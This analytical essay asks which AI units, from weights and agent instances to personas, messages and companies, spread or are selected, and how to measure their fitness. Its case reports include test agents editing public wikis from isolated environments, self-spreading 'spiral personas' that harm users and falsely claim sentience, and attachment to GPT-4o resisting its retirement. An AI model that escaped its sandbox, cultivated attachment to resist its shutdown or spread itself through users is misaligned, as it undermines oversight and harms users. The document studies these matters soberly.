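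The number of derivatives also depends on what counts as one. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Many derivatives are little more than copies in another format. The AI Wire reports that people had made 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format suited to personal computers, and that the Qwen team had published only 54 of them. If these conversions count as copies rather than offspring, Qwen has fewer derivatives, and the conversions' downloads should be added to those of the original models.

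Qwen includes more than 460 published models and multiple families, each consisting of a base model and everything derived from its weights. Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes of the same release as separate families because each is its own base model. The totals in the table therefore measure the success of a company's whole line of models, which can lead even if none of its individual families does.

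A country's share also depends on whether we credit a model to its publisher or to the developer of the model it descends from. Hugging Face attributes 41% of downloads over the year to March 2026 to Chinese models. According to *The ATOM Report*, China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the European Union's fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. But about half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. If a hobbyist in Brazil uploads a compressed Qwen model, its downloads could count for Brazil, for China or for neither. The AI Wire also reports that most American releases with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese models, so counting by descent would credit them to China.

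Download counts are almost useless for measuring the use of closed models, whose owners don't publish the weights. Such a model has a public download count of zero however many machines run it, and even a full count of its stored files could be tiny. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, found that 44% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family used one with published weights, so most of the rest relied on models that download counts miss. Qwen appeared in 22% of the single-family papers but in 62% of those that used several families. Researchers often include a model in multi-family papers only for comparison, so even a count of users can combine those who depend on a model with those who tried it briefly.

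## Reports of prompts, personas and agent instances that spread

Like files of weights, the instructions, notes and characters that people and programs add to a running model can pass from one system to another. Public repositories record what happens to the weights but not to these additions, and most of the evidence about the additions comes from case reports.

### When an agent instance has offspring

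Most agent instances leave no descendants, so the number running reflects their operator's demand and is weak evidence of whether any of them reproduced. An instance becomes a parent only if something it produced, such as a note in a memory file, a rewritten instruction or a new tool, shapes another instance.

An instance might write a script that repairs badly formatted dates and save it to a shared library, where 40 later instances load it. They inherit the script from that instance, but they may get their instructions from the operator and their notes from a different instance, so each can have several parents. If all the operator's instances load the whole library, they all have the same tools, and selection has no differences to act on. Separate lineages can form only if some instances load different versions.

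Rana and Singh think regulators should ask whether a deployed system could become a lineage, and they list five properties to check:

1. The system can replicate or create new instances autonomously.
2. Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in a form that later instances inherit.
3. The system can produce variants, for example by rewriting its instructions, creating tools, fine-tuning or merging.
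4. Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or the evasion of controls exert selection pressure.
5. The system can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's own procedures.

The list adds replication and access to Lewontin's three conditions. Selection pressure and access rule out very little, since almost every commercial agent competes for users and many can use a browser. Heredity rules out more. Rana and Singh's example of a system that calls for such checks is Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. That agent varies and keeps its changes, but improving itself within a single run is growth rather than reproduction. It would reproduce if someone started a second run from the revised prompt.

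Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memory states and tool libraries, which would let an investigator count an instance's offspring. They call for measurable thresholds, but the ones they propose are rules, such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment and a requirement to log high-risk tool use independently. They give no figure for how much heredity or variation is too much.

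### What counts as one AI

Counting offspring also requires deciding where one individual ends and the next begins. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from a single root system. Cutting down one trunk doesn't harm the others, so each trunk is an individual in one sense, but the whole grove is an individual in another.

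Kulveit sees several candidates for the individual in AI. It could be a single conversation, all the conversations that run on the same weights, or a series of updated models that keep one name and character. It could also be a character that appears on several models, or a loose collective of all the AIs trained in similar ways.

These boundaries give different counts. Suppose a model is running 10,000 conversations, and a persona appears in 300 of them and in 50 more on other companies' models. If the first company retires its model, the model will be running no conversations, but the persona will remain in 50.

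Kulveit thought fine-tuning could probably recreate a character fairly faithfully on a different model. People sometimes try to do this with only a prompt. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers gave 12 models the leaked instructions behind Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and had them write fairy tales as Sydney. The instructions have outlasted the product Microsoft wrote them for because people kept a copy.

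Training can also make models with different weights a single interactor. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a hypothetical case in which Claude and GPT take turns in one conversation and training rewards them as a single player. The pair is the interactor because the two models succeed or fail together.

### Names and phrases on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their isolated test environments. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions about public statistics, and agents further ahead posted questions and answers for those behind. An agent lasted an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so one group of agents could pass things on to the next only through the wiki pages.

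De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the complete record of edits, which preserves both what each agent wrote and what it could have seen before writing. They followed 1,201 usernames, which correspond only roughly to agents, because an agent could change its name and several agents could share one.

The agents in the test received no instructions about what to call themselves. They built names such as Sector61ScoutJan12 from smaller pieces, and only 6% of the pieces were new when an agent used them. An agent's chance of using a piece was close to the share of visible names that contained it. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of new agents used it too.

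This is a measured copying rate, which most reports in this area lack, but copying alone is not selection. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers who built each name from three pieces, copying each piece from a recent name 93% of the time and inventing it otherwise. No piece had a built-in advantage. The simulation produced 252 distinct pieces, compared with 256 in the record, and its most popular piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432. Luck and timing, without selection, could therefore explain why some pieces became popular, as can happen with baby names. The match doesn't rule out selection, though, because a small advantage for some pieces might have produced much the same totals.

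The agents also copied each other's wording, though less completely, because they had habits of their own. If a form A makes up a share $\rho$ of the examples in view and the alternative B makes up the rest, the chance that the next agent writes A is

$$P(A\mid\rho)=\mu_A+(1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and $\mu_B$ is the chance that it writes B after seeing only A. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth question, and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation, so agents copied the new terms more faithfully.

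Suppose $\mu_A$ is 0.05 and $\mu_B$ is 0.15. If 80% of the examples in view are A, the next agent writes A with a probability of 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.69. If all agents kept copying from one common pool, A's share would tend to fall to 25%, at which point the formula also gives 25%. The share would fall because the agents' habits favour B, even though they were no less likely to copy an example of A than one of B. In the Price equation, this change belongs in the copying term.

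The wiki agents had four of Rana and Singh's five properties. Their text persisted and varied, the test gave them something to succeed at, and they had access to the web. They lacked only the ability to start new instances, which OpenAI's test system did for them. Yet there is no sign that their names and phrases adapted to anything. Selection works on inherited text only if the text affects success and success affects which text gets copied. A checklist that covers only whether selection pressures exist would miss these conditions.

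### Messages passed between agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a much larger case. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents, but finds that votes and comments barely change what an agent posts later. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds much duplicated and template-like text. This suggests copying, but agents that run on the same default files could write the same things without reading each other's posts.

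*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) attributes much of the content to agents' identity files and whatever else is in their context when they write. Agents reuse and alter one another's posts, but they have no lasting memory of their interactions on the site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) mentions continuing disputes over how many of the accounts are really agents and how much people are involved.

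*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory experiments in which messages promoting various opinions were sent along chains of up to ten agents. Some messages continued to spread just as well while their content changed. For example, a message about the importance of American technology became one about the computer systems that the agents were running on. In such cases the original opinion was dying out but the habit of passing something on was not, so fitness depends on which of the two is treated as the unit of selection.

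Some variants of a message also spread better than others, but the researchers controlled the selection. They used a language model to write new versions and kept the ones that spread best. Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. The same method produced no successful message for a simulated version of Moltbook, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of messages spreading very successfully on the real site.

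### Spiral personas

People did much of the copying in the best-known reports of spreading personas. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. In the comments below the post, she says she had recorded 115 cases and guesses that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

The cases tended to develop similarly. Starting mostly in April 2025, users reported that a conscious persona had awakened in ChatGPT, usually in GPT-4o. They posted long texts by the persona about spirals, recursion and consciousness, and many later created online communities or websites for such material. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas.

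Some of the posts were "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's conversation. Others were "spores", fuller records of a particular persona that would let it continue in a new conversation or on another model. If 50 people use the same seed, they may get 50 personas with different names and histories, whereas 50 people who use the same spore are trying to recreate one persona. Users also posted manifestos and appeals for AI rights, sometimes with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of later models.

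The evidence on how faithfully these texts reproduce personas is informal. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and got a persona of the right sort about half the time. One commenter, who had been through such an episode, reported that a short text recreated the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but said models trained to reason step by step tended to drop it. Lopez also asked several models to translate a message that a persona had written in emoji and other symbols. Most found a broadly similar meaning, but she judged the fidelity rather poor. None of these trials had a control, such as a count of how often similar personas appear without a seed.

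Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it both harms the user and promotes its own spread. She thinks most of the cases fit this description, but that the personas probably developed the behaviour without malice. Raymond Douglas replied in *Persona Parasitology* that people had so far used the language of parasites mainly to describe the cases, and that the next step was to derive predictions from it.

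### Copying, coincidence and selective reporting

Personas can resemble each other without having a common ancestor. Lopez herself thinks that the main themes arose independently in most cases, and reports that some users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken for their own insights. If the themes arise independently, the resemblance comes from the model rather than from inheritance between personas. One commenter points out that Claude models also drifted towards talk of spirals, although their training data probably predated the first reports about GPT-4o.

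Papadopoulos and colleagues have better evidence for this explanation. The messages that spread well in their experiments were full of themes like those Lopez describes, so they asked a language model to write new messages without selection. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new messages, compared with 99% of those produced by selection. When they removed wording from the request that might have suggested these themes, the themes still appeared in 53% of new messages. The themes seemed to help messages spread somewhat, but they were present mostly because of the model's tendencies.

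Chat logs also suggest that a persona can claim to be conscious without a seed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and finds that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. These users are not typical, and some may have seen other people's posts. But if such claims are this common in troubled conversations, finding them in many accounts is only weak evidence of copying.

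Other commenters emphasized the users' role more. One described the model as a mirror that amplifies what people bring to it. Another suggested that people who believe a persona is sentient may spread its texts out of misguided altruism, and argued that predicting how far a text will spread requires knowing why readers pass it on. Lopez replied that people are also motivated in large part by an inflated sense of self-importance, which the AI encourages. A third commenter compared the texts to chain letters. In all these accounts, the text can still be a replicator, but people copy it for their own reasons.

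Selective reporting could make personas seem to promote their own spread more often than they do, because Lopez could find only what people had made public. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 personas urged their users to post about them, and users made public 80% of those 50 and 2% of the other 950, the public personas would include 40 that urged posting and 19 that didn't. About two thirds of the public personas would then have urged posting, compared with 5% of all personas. Lopez also did much of her searching in communities devoted to such personas, which probably made the cases look more alike.

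### What a copying rate would show

To find out whether seeds sustain themselves, researchers would need to know how many new seeds each one leads to. In another invented example, 200 people read a post containing a seed, 2% of them try it, it works for half of those, and 20% of the people it works for post a seed of their own. Each post then leads to an average of 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 new posts. Only the success rate of one half has any basis in observation, and it comes from Lopez's informal trial.

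At this rate, seeds would die out if they came only from other seeds. But if $s$ new posts arise spontaneously in each round and every post leads to $R$ others, the number of posts per round settles at

$$N=\frac{s}{1-R}$$

as long as $R$ is below 1. With 100 spontaneous posts a round and $R$ at 0.4, there would be about 167 posts a round. If a model update doubled the number of spontaneous posts, the total would also double, even though seeds were spreading no better than before.

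The timing Lopez reports fits this possibility. She suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 was the main cause of the surge in April, and she saw the phenomenon decline in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model. So a surge in reports isn't enough to show that personas were spreading from user to user.

A high copying rate alone would not establish selection among personas. *Cognition spaces* (2026), which models how ideas pass through people and language models, gives each idea a transmissibility and a rate of mutation into other ideas. Nobody has measured both for spiral personas. To show selection, researchers would have to follow rival versions of a seed through several rounds of copying and check whether the one that spread better at first still did after people and models had reworded it. The wiki record measures copying but shows no lasting advantage for any variant. In experiments,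 Papadopoulos and colleagues found variants that spread better, but they themselves chose which ones to breed from.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

A persona can also last longer because people want to keep the model behind it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

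*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts made by 381 accounts during those days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. Lai warns that these accounts may not represent users in general, and that people may exaggerate their feelings for a public audience.

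*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. That style therefore seems to have affected how long the company kept the model. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, 190 days after GPT-5 replaced it as the default.

A second campaign failed to prevent that retirement, although more people were posting by then. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its responses. The average account posted almost ten times, so far fewer people took part than the number of posts might suggest.

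Some observers see users' attachment to a model as a danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still control a model's behaviour effectively. Lopez is no longer sure that GPT-4o's return was luck, and expects later models to know that the tactic works. But selection doesn't require a model to plan anything, only to have a trait that makes people want to keep it.

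Staying in service is also different from passing traits on to later models. Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in service for longer, but Wu notes that OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore did well if fitness means months of use, but probably less well if it means passing on the tendency to attract such attachment.

It also became less clear what the campaigners were keeping. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Four days after the February retirement, OpenAI also ended outside developers' access to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. Older, dated versions remained available to developers under the GPT-4o name, but Wu found none that matched the later version many users wanted back.

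OpenAI is also withdrawing the remaining versions of GPT-4o. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the oldest one would be withdrawn on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when GPT-4o itself will stop being available to developers. One supporter has proposed that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive, so that the company would not have to keep running the model. If OpenAI did so, GPT-4o's survival would depend on whether anyone else chose to store and run the weights.

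## Market share, computing share and companies as units

OpenAI kept growing after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Because companies decide which models to train, run and retire, their success may shape later AI more than any one model's success does. This makes the company a candidate for the unit of selection. Its computing share and its market share (its fraction of the users, revenue or usage in a market) could serve as economic measures of its fitness.

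### Routines, firms and kinds of organisation

Economists asked what selection acts on in a market long before companies sold language models. In an influential 1982 book, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that markets select among firms, but that firms carry forward their routines. They compared routines to genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as setting prices, hiring staff or choosing research projects. Firms with profitable routines expand, so those routines govern more of the industry's activity. A firm with disappointing profits searches for better routines, often by imitating a rival. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian because firms acquire routines during their lives and keep them.

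On this account, the firm is the interactor and the routine is the replicator. An AI company's routines would include its recipe for training models, the tests it runs before a release and its method for deciding when to cut prices. The weights are a product of these routines. A company that trains its next model from scratch with the same recipe has copied a routine without copying any weights.

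The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted in 1977 that organisations adapt readily. They argued that past investments, internal politics and habit make organisations hard to change, so when conditions change, some kinds die out and others take over. Their approach, organisational ecology, takes as its unit the organisational form, a blueprint that many organisations share. A form's fitness is the probability that it will persist in a given environment. Specialist forms exploit one set of conditions fully, while generalist forms give up some of that success for security against change.

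AI developers come in only a few forms. OpenAI and Anthropic specialise in AI and rent most of their computing power, whereas Google and Meta own vast numbers of chips and run their AI laboratories inside much larger businesses. According to the research group Epoch AI, xAI was the only major specialist that owned most of the computing power it used, until SpaceX acquired it. If the unit of selection is the form of company, the acquisition removed the only major example of one form. It changed much less if the unit is the laboratory or its models, because the laboratory carried on inside SpaceX.

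### The replicator equation for market share

Economists often describe competition among firms with the replicator equation, which biologists also use. If firm $i$ has a market share $s_i$ and a fitness $f_i$, here the growth rate of its sales, then

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=s_i\,(f_i-\bar f),\qquad \bar f=\sum_j s_j f_j$$

A firm's share grows in proportion to both its current share and the gap between its fitness and the market average, so a small firm gains few percentage points at first even if it grows very fast.

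Suppose firm A sells $80 million of services a year and firm B sells $20 million. A's sales grow by 20% a year and B's by 50%. With yearly steps, the change in a firm's share is

$$\Delta s_i=s_i\,\frac{f_i-\bar f}{1+\bar f}$$

The average growth rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%, so B's share rises by 0.2 × 0.24/1.26, or 3.8 percentage points. The sales figures give the same result, since A now sells $96 million and B $30 million, which makes B's share 23.8%. If these growth rates continue, B overtakes A in the seventh year. A's managers might not notice a problem until late in this period, because their sales will have risen by 20% every year.

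This is the selection term of the Price equation with market share in place of population share. When fitness is defined as the growth rate, the equation is true by arithmetic. It becomes a theory when fitness depends on something economists measure separately, such as a firm's prices or the quality of its products. Forecasting also requires that growth rates, or whatever determines them, remain stable for a while.

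### Whether AI companies reproduce

Firm B had no offspring in that example. AI companies also mostly grow, shrink or persist, and the replicator equation treats growth the same way as reproduction. But at least one case looks like a birth. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). They could take their knowledge of training models and running a laboratory with them, while OpenAI kept the weights.

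If Anthropic counts as OpenAI's offspring, a lineage measure credits OpenAI with everything its largest specialist rival sells. OpenAI's managers and investors would be unlikely to count those sales as OpenAI's success. The lineage measure makes more sense for the routines that Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI, which two companies now use instead of one.

Routines and designs also pass between companies that have no such connection. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The design has been very successful, often in products that compete with Google's. Companies sometimes give away parts of their own working methods. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, the company published the code of the framework that runs its coding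 agent Codex and several other agents in September 2026. Outsiders who adopt the framework spread it without adding to OpenAI's market share.

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of imitation, though. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts, and Anthropic also lowered prices over the summer. One company may have copied the other, or both may have been responding to the same impatient customers. The same problem arises when sibling fine-tunes on Hugging Face resemble each other more than their parent.

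The field also has very few leading companies, so one lucky contract or one failed product can outweigh any steady advantage, much as chance dominates in a small population of animals. Few of these companies have had time to fail and be replaced. By contrast, a company's engineers can compare hundreds of variants of a model or an agent. Selection among companies may therefore determine whose methods spread, but it is unlikely to have built up those methods step by step.

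### Users

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products on 29 September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A month later, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than a billion monthly users for the Gemini app (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). OpenAI is probably ahead, because its monthly count can't be lower than its weekly one, while Gemini's weekly count may be well below a billion.

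Gemini's and OpenAI's user counts have grown at about the same pace. Gemini's monthly count rose 54% in a year, from 650 million. OpenAI's weekly count rose by up to 50% in a little under a year, from more than 800 million ChatGPT users in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), although the later figure covers more than ChatGPT. Neither company looks clearly fitter by growth in users.

Counting prompts gives a different impression. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore of how Americans divide their prompts among seven AI assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore gave no margins of error. If the estimates are right and the total number of prompts to all seven assistants grew by more than 40%, ChatGPT still received more prompts in June than in January.

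### Revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI took in about $10 billion, which was 2.6 times its revenue a year earlier and up from about $6.7 billion in the previous quarter. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), in which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarizes reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal.

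If OpenAI and Anthropic were the whole market, Anthropic's share would have risen from about 27% to 63% in a year, with all of that gain coming before July. In the latest quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by a factor of 1.49 and Anthropic's by 1.47, so Anthropic's share slipped from 63.4% to 63.0%, though rounding could account for much of that change. Anthropic was therefore much fitter than OpenAI over the year and about equally fit over the quarter.

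Neither pair of growth rates reliably predicts future growth. If Anthropic repeated its growth over the past year, its revenue would exceed $200 billion a quarter by the autumn of 2027, while Alphabet's entire quarterly revenue is $127.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). OpenAI's rapid summer growth had apparently stopped by autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before. The report attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. If so, a model's traits affected its company's growth, as arguments about selection among AI companies often assume.

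Annualised revenue is a loose measure. It usually means the revenue of some recent period, scaled up to a year. Landymore writes that OpenAI adds the revenue from its active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, but its annualised revenue at the end of that quarter was about $50 billion. OpenAI's method gives a higher figure for a growing company because it starts from the company's most recent business.

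The companies also record sales made through cloud companies, which keep some of the money, differently. Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay, according to its filing for a public share offering (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). With some partners, OpenAI counts only the part that it receives. The cloud companies would have to keep about 41% of Anthropic's recorded revenue to reduce it to OpenAI's $10 billion, so Anthropic probably still leads, but by less than the recorded figures suggest.

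### Tokens

Token counts measure how much text the models process, so they come closer to measuring work than user counts do. Rijo reports that Google's programming interfaces for its own models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave a figure of about 22 billion for the second quarter.

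OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, slightly fewer than Google's at about the same time. A blog post by the software vendor Panto, a weak source, puts OpenAI's figure at 15 billion in the first half of 2026, when Google's rose from 16 to 22 billion. Both comparisons put Google a little ahead. These figures cover requests from other companies' software and leave out most of what people type into ChatGPT.

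OpenRouter, a routing service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, publishes how its traffic divides among them. According to Forlini, Google's Neon model, released in late November 2026, gradually gained market share in these data. Developers who use a router can switch models easily, so the data probably reflect a popular release sooner than quarterly revenue does. However, they exclude customers who buy directly from the companies. If a large customer signs a contract with Anthropic and stops using the router, Anthropic's share on OpenRouter falls, even if the customer uses Claude more than before.

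Tokens aren't equal units of work either. A model that thinks at length before answering uses more tokens on the same question than a concise one, and a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model. A company could raise its token share by making its models more verbose.

### Computing power

Companies use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI's data page *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs would count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

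In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind about 1.58 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic used 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million and SpaceXAI about 615,000. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI bases its estimates largely on electrical power and spending. Its 90% intervals are 1.25 to 2.2 million for OpenAI and 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind, so Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

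Companies rank differently by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, with Google owning the most. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Harris defines fitness as the resources that people allot to a program's descendants, so use is the relevant measure of it. Ownership matters because the owners could take those resources away. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so some of its computing share could pass to others within about three months.

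Total use also combines two activities that affect selection differently. Serving customers runs copies of existing models, while research and training develop models that may replace them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, which would be roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents each at the December level. In 2024, a larger share went to research and training.

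A company with more total computing than another can therefore use less to serve customers. If company C has 1 million H100-equivalents and uses 30% of them for customers, while company D has 600,000 and uses 70%, C serves customers with 300,000 and D with 420,000. D runs its current models on a larger scale, but C devotes nearly four times as much computing to successors, 700,000 H100-equivalents against 180,000.

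Even investment in research computing mostly doesn't produce direct descendants. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and less to the final training of the models it released. An experimental model may contribute only a lesson that changes the training recipe, with no later model inheriting its weights.

### Three companies ranked by four measures

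The table ranks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by the most recent figures that allow a comparison. The computing figures are from December 2025, and the token figures are from the first half of 2026.

| Company | Users | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Tokens a minute through programming interfaces | Computing power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st: 1.2 billion a week | 2nd: about $10 billion | 2nd: 15 billion | 1st: 1.74 million H100-equivalents |
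| Google | 2nd: over 1 billion a month | Unranked: no separate figure for Gemini | 1st: 16–22 billion | 2nd: 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Unranked: no comparable figure | 1st: $17 billion | Unranked: no comparable figure | 3rd: 1.19 million |

Each company comes first on at least one measure. OpenAI leads in users but trails Anthropic in revenue, mainly because most of its users pay nothing. Just over 100 million of them pay, about one in twelve. Consumers provide half of OpenAI's revenue, roughly $4 per weekly user for the quarter. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from token charges and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A business that runs Claude all day on its own software can be worth as much to Anthropic as thousands of free users are to a rival.

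OpenAI also leads Google in users but seems to trail it in tokens, because the two columns describe different customers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe counts as a user but adds nothing to the interface's token count, while a bank that processes a million documents through Gemini adds many tokens and perhaps no users.

Anthropic has the highest revenue of the ranked companies and the least computing power. This is partly because the computing figures are nine months older than the revenue figures, and Anthropic has rented much more computing power since. Some of the difference may be real, since a company with few free users needs less computing power for each dollar of sales, and one that spends less on research can have high revenue now but fewer successors later.

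The row for Google covers a different entity in almost every column: an app, a set of interfaces and a laboratory. Revenue is missing because Alphabet doesn't disclose what the Gemini app earns. Using Alphabet's total revenue would put Google far ahead, but half of it, $63 billion, comes from search and related advertising. Anyone who treats "Google" as a unit of selection has to say which entity succeeds or fails as a whole. That entity is Alphabet for investors and Gemini for a developer comparing models.

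### What prices, subsidies and bundles do to the figures

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Its revenue was about $10 billion, so it spent roughly $2.10 for every dollar it took in. Some of this spending presumably went to research on future models rather than to subsidizing customers. But investors' money lets OpenAI serve about a billion people who pay it nothing directly, and all of them count towards its share of users.

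In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms fund their growth from profits. Among AI companies, investors decide which can grow before they make a profit, so both investors and customers select among companies, and they may favour different traits. OpenAI's difficulty in completing a $20 billion funding round, which Forlini mentions, could hold it back even if its users keep increasing.

Price cuts lower revenue but raise usage. According to Anthropic's filing, price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise its growth for the quarter from about 47% to nearly 52%. This overstates the lost revenue, because some customers probably used Claude more once it was cheaper.

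Revenue share is a poor guide to which weights are spreading when prices differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra in ability at a fifth of the price, and OpenAI also sells a faster tier of Astra at six times the standard price. If a customer moves the same work from standard Astra to Sol and uses the same number of tokens, OpenAI's revenue from that customer falls by 80%. If the customer moves to the faster tier instead, revenue rises sixfold, although the same weights are doing the same work.

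Bundling makes it harder to tell what customers have chosen. Google can offer Gemini to people who came to search the web, and it has said it will build its AI features in search first and make money from them later. OpenAI now lets people use their ChatGPT subscription allowance inside 16 partners' products. Someone who likes one of those products may add to ChatGPT's usage without preferring its model to others.

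Adding up every AI company's revenue to get the size of the market would also count some money twice. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, so part of what a customer pays for Claude can go on to Google and appear again as cloud revenue. Google therefore gains something when Anthropic takes a customer from Gemini, and a model of two firms competing for shares leaves this out.

### Efficiency and computing share

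A model can lose computing share by becoming more efficient. Suppose models A and B each use 100 units of computing power to serve customers, so each has a 50% share. A's developer then finds a way to do the same work with half the computing power. If demand doesn't change, A uses 50 units out of 150, and its share falls to 33%. Measured by computing share, A has become less fit, even though it has as many customers as before and costs half as much to run.

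The result depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the developer passes on the full saving, and that demand has a constant price elasticity $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Halving the price multiplies the work that customers want by $2^{\varepsilon}$, and each task needs half as much computing power, so the total becomes

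$$C'=C\times 2^{\varepsilon-1}$$

If B's use stays the same, an elasticity of 0.5 leaves A with 71 units and a 41% share. An elasticity of 1 leaves the share at 50%, and an elasticity of 1.5 raises it to 59%. Efficiency increases computing share only when demand grows enough to more than offset the saving. In practice, A would probably also take some customers from B, which would raise its share further.

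The company might also put the spare 50 units into training A's successor. The company's computing share would then stay at 50% while the share that runs A fell. A measure that counts only computing for customers would fall, whereas Harris's measure, which counts resources for descendants, might rise. Epoch AI's figures wouldn't reflect the improvement, because they measure chip capacity and not how much work a company gets out of the chips.

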